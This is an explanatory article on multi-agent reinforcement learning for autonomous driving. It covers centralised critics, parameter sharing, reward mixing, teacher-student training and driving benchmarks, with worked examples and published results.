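# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: coordination, shared information and the gap between training and deployment

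## How several cars learn to drive in one simulator, and what each can see

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous driving trains driving software by having many simulated road users learn at the same time, in traffic made up of the learners themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Almost all of this learning takes place in simulators because the programs drive terribly at first.

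To compute how traffic moves, a simulator stores the exact position, speed and destination of every vehicle, and it can pass any of this to the learning program. A car on a real road has only its own sensors and perhaps a radio. Researchers disagree about what to do with information that is available in training but not at run time.

### One car learning alone

Suppose a car is waiting at a junction to turn across the oncoming lane. It can see one oncoming car, but a parked van hides another.

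The waiting car is an *agent*, a simulated road user that chooses its own actions. An agent could also be a truck, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The *state* is the full description of the junction at one moment, including the hidden car. The agent receives only an *observation*, the part of the state its sensors can detect. This limit is called *partial observability*. The agent then takes an *action*, usually some mix of acceleration and steering. The simulator advances by a fraction of a second and returns a *reward*, a number that goes up for progress and down for a crash. The *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions. It is nearly always a neural network, and learning means adjusting that network.

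The set of actions a car chooses from can be small. Cars in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) have 91 actions, which combine seven levels of acceleration with thirteen of steering. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) give the cars in their simulator, Gigaflow, only twelve. Each action sets how fast forward and sideways acceleration change over the next 0.3 seconds. The Gigaflow cars gain reward for reaching goals and keeping to the lane, and lose it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

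What the agent maximises is the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, 100 steps is half a minute, so a crash that far ahead still affects the car's choice at the junction.

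Some policies act on the latest observation alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. For example, a cyclist who was visible two seconds ago and is now hidden behind the van is missing from the latest observation but is still on the road. In driving research, the Gigaflow network has no memory, while the policy in *CounterPlay* (2026) acts on the history of what each car has observed.

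Most studies of reinforcement learning for driving train only one car and treat all other traffic as part of the environment, according to Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. Researchers can move the other cars by replaying recorded traffic, but a replayed car follows its recorded path even when the learning car turns in front of it, and the two collide. They can also use hand-written rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, judge replayed cars far too aggressive and rule-driven ones too accommodating. One way to avoid both problems is to let the other cars learn as well.

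### The critic, and how PPO uses it

Many algorithms in this field train two networks together. The *actor* is the policy, which drives the car. The *critic* estimates V(s), the return an agent can expect from its current situation. Training uses the critic, but the deployed car does not need it.

The critic is there because the raw return is a poor guide to whether an action was good. A car on an empty road collects a high return almost whatever it does. A better question is whether things went better than expected, and the critic supplies the expectation. After each step the algorithm computes

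δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic put the return at 5.0, the step brought a reward of 0.1, and the critic puts the new situation at 6.0. Then δ = 0.1 + 0.99 × 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.04, and the action gets credit for an improvement of about one. Adding up these differences over the following steps, with shrinking weights, gives the *advantage* of the action, A. The actor then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

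How much more likely is the delicate part, because one oversized update can wreck a policy that took days to train. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, puts a limit on the step. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old one gave it. PPO maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

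min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Say the old policy braked in some situation with probability 0.10, and braking turned out to have an advantage of +2. Raising the probability to 0.12 lifts the objective from 2.0 to 2.4. Raising it further to 0.15 adds nothing, since the clipped term stays at 2.4, so the update has no reason to go there. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has nevertheless risen to 0.15, the minimum picks the unclipped −3.0 and the full penalty applies. The limit therefore caps the gain from any one batch of experience and leaves the cost of a mistake uncapped.

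In each round of training, many copies of the current policy drive for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then computes advantages, passes over the batch several times to improve both networks, discards the batch and starts again with the new policy. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 marks a random policy and 1 the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, worse than a random policy. Gigaflow and *CounterPlay* both train their drivers with PPO.

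### Many cars at once

With several learners the formal model is a *partially observed stochastic game*, which some papers call a partially observable Markov game. It has these parts:

- N agents, numbered 1 to N;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the traffic;
- for each agent i, a set of actions aᵢ and a set of observations oᵢ;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), which gives the probability of each next state once every agent has acted;
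- for each agent i, its own reward rᵢ;
- the discount factor γ.

At every step, all the agents receive their observations and choose their actions at the same time. The simulator applies the actions together and gives each agent a reward. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted return. If all agents received one common reward, the game would be a team problem, which is the case much of the theory in Amato's introduction covers. Driving is usually not a team problem. *CoPark* (2026), which trains cars to share a car park, treats the task as "general-sum", meaning that one car's gain need not be another's loss. Each car aims for its own slot.

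The game is hard because each car observes something different. Amato points out that a team whose members all see the full state could compute one joint plan and give each member its part, but this doesn't work when they see different things. Having one program steer every car is also impractical, because there are too many joint actions. The 32-car scenes in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, with 91 actions per car, have 91³² joint actions at each step, roughly 5 × 10⁶².

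Most driving work therefore uses *parameter sharing*, in which each car makes its own decisions but all cars share one policy network, trained on the experience of all of them. This works because every car faces the same kind of problem when the simulator describes the scene from that car's own position, as in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). *Self-play* means training an agent in traffic controlled by copies of itself, which happens automatically when cars share a policy. In *CoPark*, for example, the same network drives every car in the lot.

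Cars that share one policy need not all drive alike. In *reward conditioning*, the policy receives the weights of its reward terms as an input. Each car in *CounterPlay* draws a set of preferences for safety, comfort, lane position and target speed at the start of an episode, and one network learns to drive in all these styles. Engineers then choose a single setting for the car they deploy. Cars in Gigaflow also receive random weights, so a few of them will run a red light, and no car can see the others' weights.

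Cars that learn together face a problem that a car learning alone does not, because the other drivers' behavior changes during training. Early on, pulling out in front of oncoming cars ends in a crash because they have not yet learned to brake. Many updates later they do brake, and the same move from the same spot succeeds. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) call the environment *non-stationary* from the standpoint of any single learner. In the notation above, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) stays fixed, but agent 1 controls only a₁, and the result of a₁ depends on the policies of the other N − 1 agents, which keep changing. Stored experience therefore goes out of date. PPO avoids the worst of this by collecting new driving data for each update, but its critic is still estimating returns in traffic that will behave differently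 later in training.

The learning signal also gets noisier as agents are added. Lowe and colleagues analyze a simple case where N agents each pick one of two actions at random and receive a reward only if all their actions match. The probability that one sample moves the policy in the right direction is proportional to 0.5ᴺ, so each extra agent halves it.

Their remedy relies on the fact that the environment stops shifting for a learner that can see every agent's action. During training, they give each agent a *central critic*, which receives the observations and actions of all agents, while the actor still receives only its own agent's observation. This is an instance of *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE), in which training uses data from all agents but each agent then acts on its own observations alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that CTDE is a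 design principle rather than a single algorithm, and Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined it. He counts as centralised information anything used in training that would be unavailable in execution.

### What the simulator holds and the waiting car lacks

*Privileged information* is the general term for facts that the learner can have in the simulator and the car cannot have at run time. For the car behind the van the two sides look like this:

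| | In the simulator | In the waiting car at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cars' positions and speeds | Exact values | Sensor estimates, with some error |
| The car behind the van | Exact position and speed | Nothing, unless an earlier glimpse or a radio message fills it in |
| Other drivers' goals | The destination set for each car | A guess from indicators, lane and speed |
| Their next actions | Available once every policy has chosen, before anything moves | Unknown until the cars move |
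| The policy they follow | The network itself and its style settings | Unknown; often a person is driving |

One way to use privileged information, which is available only during training, is to give it to a central critic. Another is to train a *teacher*, a policy that drives very well because it has this information. A *student* then learns to copy the teacher's actions from ordinary observations. In both arrangements, the privileged information shapes the final driver but is never an input to it.

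Simulators differ in how much they hide from each car. A Gigaflow car observes the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not their accelerations, goals or driving styles. It would also observe a car behind a parked van, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not explicitly model blocked views. They treat a static obstacle as a vehicle that never moves, so the van and the car behind it are listed as separate road users. They argue that the cap of 20, in worlds of up to 150 vehicles, gets the policy used to limited visibility. Perhaps it does, but the cap removes more distant cars, so it does not reproduce a parked van hiding a nearby one.

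Simulators that start from recordings have the opposite problem. The recordings come from the sensors of a vehicle that drove through the junction, so any car those sensors never reached is missing from the simulator.

### Four gaps between the simulator and the road

A policy that drives well in training can fail on the road for four separate reasons, and curing one leaves the others alone.

The gap in the table comes from missing observations. A policy that received the hidden car's state as an input throughout training has never had to act without it. A policy trained from the start on only its own sensor view doesn't have this problem, at least where the simulator hides what a real van would block from view.

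Even that policy meets different drivers after training. In self-play every oncoming driver is a copy of the policy, and copies can settle on habits that people do not share, such as always slowing down for a car that creeps forward. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to deploying self-play drivers, because a policy that maximises its reward may be unpredictable to the people around it and unable to coordinate with them safely.

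Simulated cars also move differently from real ones. Gigaflow uses a "bicycle model", which treats each axle as a single wheel, but a real car on a wet road turns and brakes differently. To prepare for this, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues vary how strongly each simulated car responds to throttle and steering, by factors between 0.8 and 1.25. The *sim-to-real gap* is the total performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to a physical vehicle. Differences in physics and imperfect sensors both contribute to it. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, say that the size of the gap depends largely on the quality of the simulator.

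Messages can also go missing or arrive late. *Vehicle-to-everything communication* (V2X) means radio messages between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment. A camera on the far side of the junction could in principle use it to report the hidden car. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so a report that is half a second old is wrong by about seven metres, more than the car's length. Methods that let every agent act on everyone's information assume "fast, free and perfect communication", in Amato's words, and Li and colleagues say that fully central control is difficult in real driving partly because it needs real-time links.

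### The benchmarks and what each one scores

A few test beds appear repeatedly in the literature, and they define good driving in conflicting ways. Some papers report *zero-shot* results on them, meaning that the policy was not trained on that benchmark's data.

CARLA is an open-source simulator with three-dimensional towns, weather, and simulated cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). Its benchmark routes are one to three kilometres long and take several minutes to drive. The car meets staged hazards, such as a pedestrian darting into the road, which the designers modelled on a US typology of pre-crash situations. Each infraction lowers the score, and running a red light lowers it nearly as much as hitting another vehicle.

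The scenarios in nuPlan come from recordings of human drivers in places with left-hand and right-hand traffic, and last at most about 14 seconds. The surrounding cars follow the middle of their lanes under a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. The score strongly rewards forward progress and deducts points for hard braking. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that it does not account for red lights, so running one can raise the score.

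*Waymax* (2023) is a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo that can run many agents at once on graphics processors. One of its two showcase scenes shows a car waiting to turn into oncoming traffic. Waymax takes its starting positions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records the tracks of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in real urban traffic ten times a second. The dataset has 486,995 training scenarios of 9.1 seconds each and 44,097 for validation. Researchers who test a driver in Waymax mostly report collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route. The other cars typically follow the logged drivers' paths at speeds set by the Intelligent Driver Model.

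The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge uses the same dataset, but to test whether simulated road users behave like real ones. Given 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, an entry must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. For each of nine measurements, the evaluators make a histogram from the 32 versions and check how much probability it gives to what really happened. Four of the measurements cover motion, such as speed and turning rate. Three cover interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two cover position relative to the road edge. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and road departures count double.

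Montali and colleagues found that copying the real recording 32 times scored 0.722, which they treat as a practical ceiling short of a perfect score, while cars that held their last speed and heading scored 0.287. A high score does not mean safe driving, because real traffic includes near misses and occasional crashes, and an entry that removes them all is less realistic. The test largely leaves out hidden vehicles, because an entry has to simulate only the road users visible when the recording stops. It can omit a car that comes out from behind a van two seconds later. The 2025 rules on Waymo's *sim agents* page add a measurement for traffic-light violations and change how the time to collision is computed, so earlier and later scores are not on the same scale.

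### Three positions on the missing information

One approach uses every vehicle's data during training, mainly through a central critic, but leaves each car with only its own sensors once deployed. Another trains independent drivers against copies of themselves, each using its own observations, and relies on an enormous amount of simulated driving to teach them to cope with what they cannot see. A third has vehicles keep sharing information by radio while they drive, so that less of it is missing.

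## Use every vehicle's data in training and only the car's own sensors on the road

Researchers who favour central training want the learning program to use everything the simulator holds, provided the finished driver never needs it. Lowe and colleagues apply this rule to their own method, in which the critic may use extra data during training but each policy gets only its own car's observation on the road. They also see little difficulty in giving the learner access to the other agents' policies, because a simulator usually holds those too.

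This approach is common in driving research but not universal. Li and colleagues report that most studies with several learning cars either use global information in training and then have each car act alone, or have each car both learn and act on local information.

### A critic that takes in every car

Lowe and colleagues built MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) around a central critic. Car i has an actor μᵢ, which turns the car's own observation oᵢ into one definite action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. It also has a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), which estimates car i's expected return if the traffic is in situation x and the N cars take actions a₁ to a_N. In the simplest version, x is a list of all the cars' observations, and the programmer can add exact state information to it.

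Training repeats three steps:

1. The cars drive, and the program adds random noise to their actions so that they try different things. It stores each moment as a record of x, all the actions, all the rewards, and the situation x′ that followed.
2. The program draws old records at random and corrects each critic, so that Qᵢ moves closer to y = rᵢ + γ·Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′). This is the reward car i received plus the discounted value of what came next, where a₁′ to a_N′ are the actions the actors would choose in x′. (Slowly updated copies of the networks compute y, which keeps the target steady.)
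3. The program changes the weights θᵢ of each actor in the direction

∇J(θᵢ) = average of [ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) ]

The factor ∇Qᵢ is the slope of the critic with respect to car i's own action. It shows whether the car's return would have gone up if it had accelerated slightly harder while all the others did what they did. The factor ∇μᵢ gives the change in the actor's weights that would make it accelerate slightly harder when it receives oᵢ. Multiplying the two factors gives a change in the weights that raises the return.

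Take again the car that is waiting to turn while a parked van blocks part of its view. Suppose a hidden car is approaching in one out of ten such moments. The critic receives the hidden car's position, so in that one moment its slope for "accelerate" is steeply negative, say −8. In the other nine it is mildly positive, say +0.5. The actor receives the same observation every time, so its weights move by the average, 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 8 = −0.35. The car learns to hold back behind parked vans, although it never learns whether a car is there on a particular day. (Researchers dispute whether a critic with this extra knowledge teaches better than one with the car's own limited view.)

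The example also explains why engineers can discard the critic after training. Qᵢ appears in the formula for changing θᵢ but not in μᵢ. Once training ends, the car computes μᵢ(oᵢ) from fixed weights and its own observation, without the other cars' data. A driver trained by ordinary Q-learning would need all of Q's inputs on the road, because it chooses each action by comparing Q values. Lowe and colleagues give this as their reason for using an actor and a critic.

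Reusing old driving data also becomes more reliable, because each record includes every car's action and so stays valid when the other drivers' policies change. Only the actions in y depend on the current policies, and the program recomputes those.

In 2017, researchers tested this approach in two-dimensional simulations with a few moving agents. In one, a "speaker" knew which of three landmarks was the target but could only send signals, while a "listener" could move but did not know the target. The listener reached the right landmark 84 per cent of the time with MADDPG and 32 per cent with the same algorithm using separate local critics. Lowe and colleagues suspect that local learners fail here because their feedback is inconsistent. A speaker that sends the right signal still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way. A driving agent faces the same problem when it yields correctly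 and another car hits it anyway. In a task closer to traffic, where two agents had to spread out over landmarks without colliding, MADDPG roughly halved the collisions.

According to Amato, few people still use MADDPG itself, but its central critic has spread widely.

### The same idea with PPO

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) presents MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. The actor maximizes PPO's clipped objective plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The critic, a network V(s), estimates the team's return from global information and does not take actions as input. Agents of the same kind share one actor and one critic.

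PPO uses the value function V only to compute advantages during training, and a better V makes them less noisy. V can be discarded after the last update, so it can take any input the simulator offers.

Yu and colleagues tried several inputs to the centralized critic in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles with 2 to 27 units on the learning side, and found that the choice mattered a good deal. Concatenating all the units' observations worked badly, particularly in the larger battles. The game's global state summary did better but left out details that an individual unit needs, such as which actions it can currently take. The best inputs combined that summary with the unit's own observation, and removing duplicated entries helped on some maps.

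The central critic's advantage over local critics was uneven. On most StarCraft maps, MAPPO performed about as well as independent PPO, in which the critic receives only the agent's own observation. On the map where 27 units face 30, MAPPO won 93.8 per cent of games and independent PPO won 69.5 per cent. Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, is a cleaner test because the missing information is well defined. There the central critic also received the player's own cards. This made no real difference with two players, where the average score out of 25 was 23.89 with the central critic and 24.00 without it. With five players the central critic was clearly ahead, at 23.04 against 20.75.

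Yu and colleagues also found that multi-agent PPO tolerates less reuse of data than the single-agent version. For hard tasks, they recommend at most ten passes over each batch and a clipping bound ε below 0.2. They suspect that large updates change each agent's environment too quickly for the agents to adapt.

These games differ from driving because they all give the team one shared reward and a short list of possible actions, whereas each car has its own destination and a steering angle that varies continuously.

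### Thirty cars and one critic

A junction has more cars than most of these games have players, and the set of cars keeps changing. Lowe and colleagues concede that the input to their critic grows in proportion to the number of agents. Suppose a program describes each car with ten numbers for its position, heading, speed and route, and two for its steering and throttle. A critic that takes these as one list has 360 inputs for 30 cars and 480 for 40. A computer can handle that many, but the network has to learn a function whose inputs change meaning as cars leave and arrive. The same twelve inputs may describe the car ahead at one moment and a car on the far side of the junction a few seconds later.

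Lowe and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a critic that takes input only from agents in a certain neighbourhood. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, tested several critics of this kind on a simulated roundabout. One took the states of the four nearest cars as a list. Another took the average state of all cars within ten metres, so its input stayed the same size however many cars there were. Averaging made training steadier than listing did, and adding the neighbours' actions made it steadier still.

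Another answer is to split the team's value into one piece per car. QMIX gives each car an action-value function that uses only its own observation, and a mixing network combines these into one value for the team. The mixing network is constrained so that the team's value never falls when one car's own value rises. When every car picks the action with its own highest value, their joint action therefore also has the highest team value. This avoids the difficulty with Q-learning, because after training the cars can choose actions without the mixing network, which is the part that needs everyone's data. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) applies QMIX to lane changes by automated vehicles that try to form platoons, strings of vehicles that follow one another closely. If each vehicle is rewarded for its own speed or spacing, it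 may learn to abandon its platoon to follow a faster human driver, which a value for the whole team can count as a loss.

### Sharing rewards instead of observations

Peng and colleagues ended up with a method that leaves the critics local and lets each car learn from its neighbours' rewards. They call it Coordinated Policy Optimization, or CoPO. They had found that cars trained only for their own reward rush into the middle of a junction and block it. Cars trained only for the group can learn to sacrifice themselves, which is not how traffic works either. So they mix the two:

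r = rᵢ·cos φ + r_N·sin φ

Here rᵢ is the car's own reward, r_N is the average reward of the cars within a fixed radius, and φ is an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. At 0 degrees the car counts only its own reward. At 90 it counts only the others' reward, and at −90 it gains when they lose. If a car brakes to let another in, its own reward might be −0.2 while its neighbours average 1. With φ = 30 degrees the mixed reward is 0.866 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.33. The car therefore learns to brake there more often, whereas training on its own reward alone would teach it to avoid braking.

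Each car draws its angle φ from a bell curve, and the training program learns the curve's centre and width, so no one has to choose φ by hand. To do so, the program estimates how a small change in the curve would alter the next policy update, and whether the altered policy would raise the average reward of all the cars in the scene.

CoPO trains a policy network and three critic networks that predict the car's own reward, its neighbours' reward and the average reward of all cars. All four networks receive only the car's own observation. The other cars' data enters training through the neighbours' and average rewards, which a car on the road could not know. By Amato's broad definition, this is still centralised training.

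The experiments ran in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, with up to 40 cars on the road at the start. Each training run lasted about a million simulator steps, which is roughly 55 hours of traffic, or over 2,000 hours of driving when added up across the cars. At the tollgate, cars had to stop for three seconds before passing, and in the car park they could reverse to make room. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination, averaged over eight training runs. "Growing traffic" is independent PPO that starts with a quarter of the cars and adds the rest in stages.

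| Scene (cars at the start) | Independent PPO | Growing traffic | PPO with averaged-neighbour critic | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (40) | 70.8 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 73.7 |
| Junction without lights (30) | 60.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate (40) | 82.9 | 73.7 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck (20) | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 79.7 |
| Car park (10) | 61.1 | 60.6 | 54.0 | 65.0 |

CoPO performs best in every setting, but its lead is large only at the junction, where cars constantly have to settle who goes first. In these 2021 results, between one in seven and one in three cars fail to arrive even with CoPO.

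The neighbour critic's results don't fit well with the central-critic idea. Extra information helped at the junction but did harm or made no difference in the other four scenes. When Peng and colleagues added central critics to CoPO itself, success fell and training became unstable in some scenes. They attribute this to the changing set of neighbours.

When every car was rewarded with the average reward of all the cars, no car reached its destination in any of the five scenes. One car's braking barely changes an average over 40 cars, so the learner cannot tell which actions affected the reward. Rewarding cars only for their neighbours' success gave success rates of 66.8 per cent at the junction and 6.3 per cent in the car park, and the learned mixture did better than both.

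Peng and colleagues changed the number of cars after training. At the roundabout and the junction, independent PPO and the neighbour-critic version did worse in light traffic than in the heavy traffic they had trained in, which suggests that the cars had learned behaviour specific to that traffic density. CoPO did not have this problem in those two scenes, though every method had it to some degree in the car park.

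### Merging from a ramp

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) applied the same ideas to motorway merging among human-like drivers in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*. They simulated 520 metres of road with a 100-metre merge lane. In the densest setting, four to six automated cars share the road with three to five cars that follow a standard car-following formula and a lane-change rule. Each automated car observes the five nearest vehicles within 150 metres and, every fifth of a second, chooses whether to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or cruise.

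One network drives all the automated cars, and its critic receives the same observation as the actor. As in CoPO, training uses other cars' rewards. Each car learns from the plain average of its own reward and its neighbours', so a car with reward −0.2 and one neighbour at 1 would get 0.4. The reward weighs a collision 200 times as heavily as a full score for speed. It also penalises a car on the ramp more as it nears the end of its lane, to stop it from waiting there.

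At every traffic level, the local average beat a reward averaged over all automated cars. In the densest setting, with at most six learners, the global average failed outright.

The trained cars had a collision rate of 0.07 in medium traffic and 0.16 in dense traffic. Chen and colleagues then added a *safety supervisor*, which predicts every vehicle's path eight steps (1.6 seconds) ahead, goes through the automated cars in order of urgency, and replaces any action that leads to a conflict. This cut collisions to zero at all three traffic levels. The best competing method in dense traffic, a reinforcement learner trained on the global reward, had a collision rate of 0.18.

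The 0.16 figure better reflects what a car can do on its own sensors, because the supervisor depends on communication at run time. It requires the intended action of every automated car, and Chen and colleagues propose that a roadside station collect these intentions by radio and send back corrections. The supervisor's predictions were also easier to make in this simulator, because it used the same formulas that drove the human-like cars, apart from some random noise. Chen and colleagues point out that the simulated human drivers' lane-change rule ignores where the merge lane ends, so these drivers sometimes cause delays that real ones would not.

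### Critics that sort out who affects whom

Work from 2026 focuses on how the central critic processes its input. *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) trains automated cars with a critic that receives the global state. According to the paper, a plain critic has this information but no effective way to use it. The paper's fixes include a team reward that concentrates training on the most difficult interactions.

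*COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed test of a structured critic at a crowded junction. Every car is automated, and there are no traffic lights. During training, each car has a local critic for its own progress and a central critic for the average reward of all cars. The actor learns from the sum of the two. On the road, each car keeps only the actor, a small network that takes about a quarter of a millisecond per decision.

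For every pair of cars, the central critic first uses a small network to compress the states and actions of both into 20 numbers. A second network must be able to predict the first car's next observation, position and reward from these numbers, so they have to capture how one car affects the other. An attention network then weights all the cars by their importance to the one being evaluated and combines them into one value. Because it takes a weighted sum, it works with any number of cars, and their order makes no difference.

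Zhang and colleagues also subtract a baseline, an estimate of the team's return that leaves out the car's own action, to isolate what that car contributed. In their formula for the actor, this baseline does not depend on the actor's weights, so subtracting it does not change the gradient. Any benefit must come from something else, perhaps layers that the baseline shares with the rest of the critic.

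They compared the result with older methods in three MetaDrive scenes, training each method eight times and testing each run for 20 episodes. Each cell shows the percentage of cars that arrived, then the percentage that hit another car.

| Method | Junction (30 cars) | Roundabout (40) | Bottleneck (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 70.0 / 18.0 | 67.0 / 10.5 | 71.5 / 11.1 |
| PPO with a plain central critic | 65.7 / 24.4 | 71.6 / 20.2 | 70.1 / 14.2 |
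| CoPO | 75.2 / 16.4 | 69.0 / 11.8 | 70.6 / 10.6 |
| Independent TD3 | 72.7 / 21.8 | 81.1 / 12.1 | 87.9 / 6.6 |
| COIN | 88.8 / 3.9 | 90.7 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 1.6 |

COIN is built on TD3, a single-agent algorithm that, like MADDPG, learns from stored experience. Its central critic is therefore most fairly compared with independent TD3, which already beats CoPO in two of the three scenes. Compared with independent TD3, the central critic raises the success rate by 16 percentage points at the junction and by 8 to 10 points in the other two scenes, and it cuts collisions by about three quarters or more.

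The row for the plain central critic shows the opposite result. PPO cars that trained with everyone's data in an unstructured critic collided more often than independent PPO cars in all three scenes. COIN showed a similar pattern when Zhang and colleagues removed both its pairwise stage and its attention network. Success at the junction fell to 67.6 per cent, below independent TD3, which has no central critic. Restoring either component alone raised it above 80 per cent. So the evidence supports central critics in dense traffic when they identify which cars matter to which, but giving a critic the whole scene without that structure has repeatedly failed to help.

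COIN's cars also coped with numbers of vehicles they had not trained with. More than 90 per cent arrived when fewer than 24 cars started at the junction, and 84 per cent with 36. A successful crossing took them 510 steps on average, against 469 for independent TD3 cars, roughly as one would expect of cars that give way. Zhang and colleagues add that the cars sometimes move abruptly or stray from their lane lines, because training sets no explicit limits based on vehicle dynamics. The reward has no term for comfort either. The researchers also had eight small robots act out COIN's paths on a model junction, but a motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, so the experiment did not test sensing.

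A car with an 89 per cent success rate still drives poorly by any ordinary standard. All the cars also had the same policy and style of training, which a human driver would not share. The independent methods had limited training too, with the TD3 cars trained for about a million simulator steps.

### Teacher and student

A critic influences the driver through rewards. A teacher gives it the answer directly. The usual procedure has five steps:

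1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning on the exact state, including hidden cars and, if useful, other drivers' goals. This is a much easier problem than driving from sensors, so the teacher becomes good quickly.
2. Let the teacher drive, and record at each moment both the exact state s and the observation o that an ordinary car would have had.
3. Train a student to produce the teacher's action from o alone, by shrinking the average difference between π_student(o) and π_teacher(s).
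4. Let the student drive. For every situation it gets into, look up the exact state in the simulator and have the teacher label it with the action it would take there.
5. Add these labelled situations to the collection, retrain the student on everything, and return to step 4 until the student stops improving.

The loop in steps 4 and 5, often called dataset aggregation or DAgger, lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which it would never see if it learned only from its teacher's drives. Suppose it steers slightly too far left on every bend. After a few seconds it is half a metre out of position, which never happened to the teacher, so it has no example of how to get back. Labelling the student's own drives provides those examples, and in a simulator the teacher can label a million moments without anyone sitting in a car.

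The student can use any input the real car will have, including camera images. With many cars in the scene, one teacher network can label an action for each car at every step, and one student network can learn from all the labels. But the teacher may act on something the student cannot see, such as an empty lane behind a van, and the student then cannot tell when to copy it.

The teacher need not be a learned policy, or even a very good driver. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CARLA's Traffic Manager, the rule-based program that moves the simulator's background cars. The Traffic Manager has the exact state of all vehicles and suggests actions to a single learning car at T-junctions and four-way junctions without lights. The car uses this advice alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, then is tested without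 it on three junctions it did not train on. Because the car also learns from reward, it can in principle become a better driver than the Traffic Manager, which cannot be expected of a car trained only to copy it.

Privileged information can also serve as something to predict. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, have each agent compress its own observation into a short list of numbers z, which its policy then uses. During training one extra network tries to reconstruct the privileged state s from z. Another tries to reconstruct the message m that the agent would have received from its neighbours if they had been able to talk. The errors go into the training objective:

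loss = PPO loss + λ_W·|ŝ − s|² + λ_I·|m̂ − m|²

The λ weights set how much the reconstruction counts. Because s and m must be reconstructed from z, z has to keep whatever in the observation hints at them. For example, a car slowing down for no visible reason may reveal a pedestrian behind the van. Both extra networks are removed after training, and the agent acts on its own observation without any radio. Lee and colleagues prefer this to real messages, which can fail when bandwidth is short or an attacker corrupts them. Driving is one of their four test areas.

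When something leaves no trace in the observation, the best prediction under squared error is the average over all the possibilities, which limits what z can learn about it. If s has a yes-or-no entry for "a car is behind the van", and a car is there a tenth of the time, the best prediction is 0.1, which a cautious driver can use. But if s contains the hidden car's position, the average may be a spot where no car ever drives.

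## Train independent drivers against copies of themselves, at very large scale

Independent training doesn't use the extra information. Each simulated car learns from what a car could observe, one network drives all of them, and an enormous amount of simulated driving makes up for the missing central view. This approach was a weak baseline in the 2021 experiments by Peng and colleagues, but those cars drove little more than 2,000 hours in total. The cars in Gigaflow, which learned in much the same way, drove 9,500 years in total, roughly forty thousand times as much.

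### One network and many separate learners

Each round of independent PPO with parameter sharing has four steps:

1. The simulator gives each car i its own observation oᵢ. The shared policy turns this into a probability for each possible action, and the program draws one action per car.
2. The simulator moves all the cars at once and gives each its own reward rᵢ and next observation oᵢ′.
3. For each car, the program computes advantages from that car's own rewards and observations, exactly as for a car learning alone.
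4. The program pools the records of all the cars and updates the one network to increase PPO's clipped objective, averaged over every car and every step.

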